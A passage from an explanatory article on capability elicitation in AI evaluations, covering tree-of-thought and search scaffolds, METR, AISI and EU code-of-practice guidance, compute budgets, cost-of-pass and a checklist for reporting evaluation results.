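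| Tree-of-thought | not enough data | none | about 100 times or more |
| LATS, an agent that uses tree search | more than 10 | HumanEval (programming) | about 80 times |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a trained evaluator | more than 26 | GSM8K | about 200 times |

To estimate the gain from LATS, Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 using LATS search with GPT-4 using a basic few-shot prompt, and assumed that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train. By the same reasoning, tree-of-thought would be equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation on the Game of 24, where GPT-3.5 solved 19% with tree-of-thought and GPT-4 solved 7.3% with direct prompting.

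But that estimate means little, as a more exact calculation shows. With direct prompting, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only 1.3 points, while the search added 13 points to GPT-3.5's score. If every tenfold increase in training computation added another 1.3 points, matching the search would take ten such increases, or ten billion times as much computation. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain can mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test, even if the method isn't very useful in general.

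The estimates have other weaknesses. Researchers may choose tests that favor their own methods, and the gain can change with model size. The chain-of-thought figures are probably too high because Google's model, the largest in the comparison, was undertrained for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains in data from newer models. None of these figures measures what the methods would add to a reasoning model in 2026.

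They are still a useful warning that a poor prompt can make a model look like one trained with far less computation. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available methods in tests for dangerous capabilities and treating the results as lower bounds. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that developers act before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered a danger threshold met if it passed half the tasks.

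### What do evaluators and regulators require?

METR's 2024 guidelines set a minimum of chain-of-thought reasoning, command-line access and a way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or the program around it, "you should use the highest-performing version". Evaluators should then declare that they don't know of "any easy ways the model performance could be dramatically improved", and ideally another team tries to find some.

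METR also distinguishes failures caused by a lack of ability from those that are easy to fix, such as refusals, software bugs and badly formatted answers. Evaluators may correct these easily fixed failures and run the task again, or count them as successes. They should try to fix reasoning mistakes on the development problems, but must not correct any that remain in the final test. By this standard, an evaluator should repair an unreadable answer format but would normally count an illegal move in Blocksworld as a failure.

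Counting repaired failures as successes makes sense for estimating the most a model could do, but when comparing models it could favour whichever one the evaluator examined most closely. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses, and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

AISI's protocol starts with a baseline and a pilot study. Its researchers then look for "egregious failures" and work on "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance", including chain-of-thought. They record both the methods that helped and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

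In the European Union, the main document is a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". The methods should match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include adjusting the prompt, the surrounding program and the computation allowed per task.

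Companies can also show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. METR's sample safety framework (2025), partly based on the code, likewise calls for "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques" and adds safety margins. This wording sets a level of effort but leaves the choice of method to the evaluator, so a company could meet it without a tree search if another method worked better.

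Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found reports of flexible token limits in hacking tests and of pass@5 scores in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pass@5 score counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so using it assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt.

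METR (2026) describes another approach in the system card for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. On several AI research tasks, the model had to beat the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Whether a model passes can depend on how much computation it is allowed to use.

### Which budget should the score use?

METR's 2026 note compares several ways to report a score when more spending improves it. Reporting the score at one fixed budget works well if scores level off early, but otherwise it may miss much of what the model can do. Another option is to raise the budget until the score levels off, but some scores don't level off at any affordable budget. An evaluator can also fix a target score and report the cost of reaching it with each model, although this gives no figure for a model that never reaches the target.

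A related measure, cost-of-pass, divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. Applying the same idea to GPT-4's results on the Game of 24 gives the cost per solved game:

| Method | Cost per game | Games solved | Cost per solved game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers and a checker | $0.13 | 33% | $0.39 |
| 100 chains and a checker | $0.47 | 49% | $0.96 |
| Algorithm of Thoughts | $0.22 | 71% | $0.31 |
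| Tree-of-thought | $0.74 | 74% | $1.00 |

Judged by cost per solved game, 100 direct answers look much better than tree-of-thought, although they solved fewer than half as many games. That cost would also rise if the evaluator kept trying, because the remaining games are the hard ones. Cost per solved game is therefore useful alongside the score but is a poor replacement for it.

The safest choice is to report the score at several budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and treats the result as a lower bound if the score is still rising at the largest one.

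A larger token budget doesn't always help. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the usual budgets on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on FrontierMath, average scores rose by about 12 points on each. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, nearly doubling the usual maximum added 0.3 points. A pilot on a few problems could show whether a larger budget is worth paying for.

### Does a search program measure the model?

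One objection to using tree-of-thought in an evaluation is that the score measures the whole system, not just the model. If a program lists the legal actions, records dead ends and checks whether the goal has been reached, the model does only part of the planning.

People also use models as part of larger systems. METR's guidelines note that users of a widely available model may try many prompts and tools, and that someone who steals a model or downloads an open one can modify it further. A test for dangerous capabilities would miss a real risk if it left out a search program that attackers could easily write.

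This is a good reason to report the system's score, but not to give the model all the credit. It applies only to systems that someone could build. McFadyen and colleagues argue that telling a model whether its answer is correct is most realistic when checkers exist, as they do for computer code and formal proofs. A Blocksworld planner can have such a checker, but someone solving a new crossword doesn't have the answer key.

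An evaluator can estimate the model's contribution by keeping the program and replacing the model's decisions with random ones, as Wang and colleagues did with pruning in the Game of 24. If random choices do nearly as well, the program accounts for most of the performance. Running two models in the same program also compares them fairly, but only on how well they work inside that program.

### What should the report include?

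Evaluators can easily overlook the help a method gets from a checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. This added 25.2 points when the program reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the second figure depends on a checker, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, including one the model later replaced. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of their benchmarks.

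Readers also need to know how precise a score is. Many people overstate the precision of the measurements in METR's study of how long a task AI can complete, according to a METR note (2026) by one of the study's main authors. Reporting an interval with a score makes it harder to overstate its precision.

The checklist below uses tree-of-thought with GPT-4 on the Game of 24 as an example.

| What to report | Why | Example |
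|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | A small change in wording can decide whether a method works. | the released prompts for proposing steps, judging them and writing the answer |
| Solved examples | They can teach the format, the rules or the solution. | one for proposing steps and eight for judging them |
| Thinking setting | A "direct" answer may follow a long chain of reasoning. | GPT-4 had no thinking mode |
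| Samples | More attempts give more chances to succeed. | three judgments per candidate, five states kept per step, one answer submitted |
| Checker access | Picking out a correct answer is easier than producing one reliably. | none during the search |
| Tokens spent | Extra computation may explain the gain. | 5,500 generated and probably about 14,000 in prompts |
| Score against budget | A score that is still rising is only a lower bound. | 45% with one state kept per step, 74% with five |
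| Interval | A small gap may be due to chance. | 65% to 82%, from 100 games |
| Result with a second method | A lead may depend on the method. | GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 55 points with tree-of-thought, but by one point with chain-of-thought |
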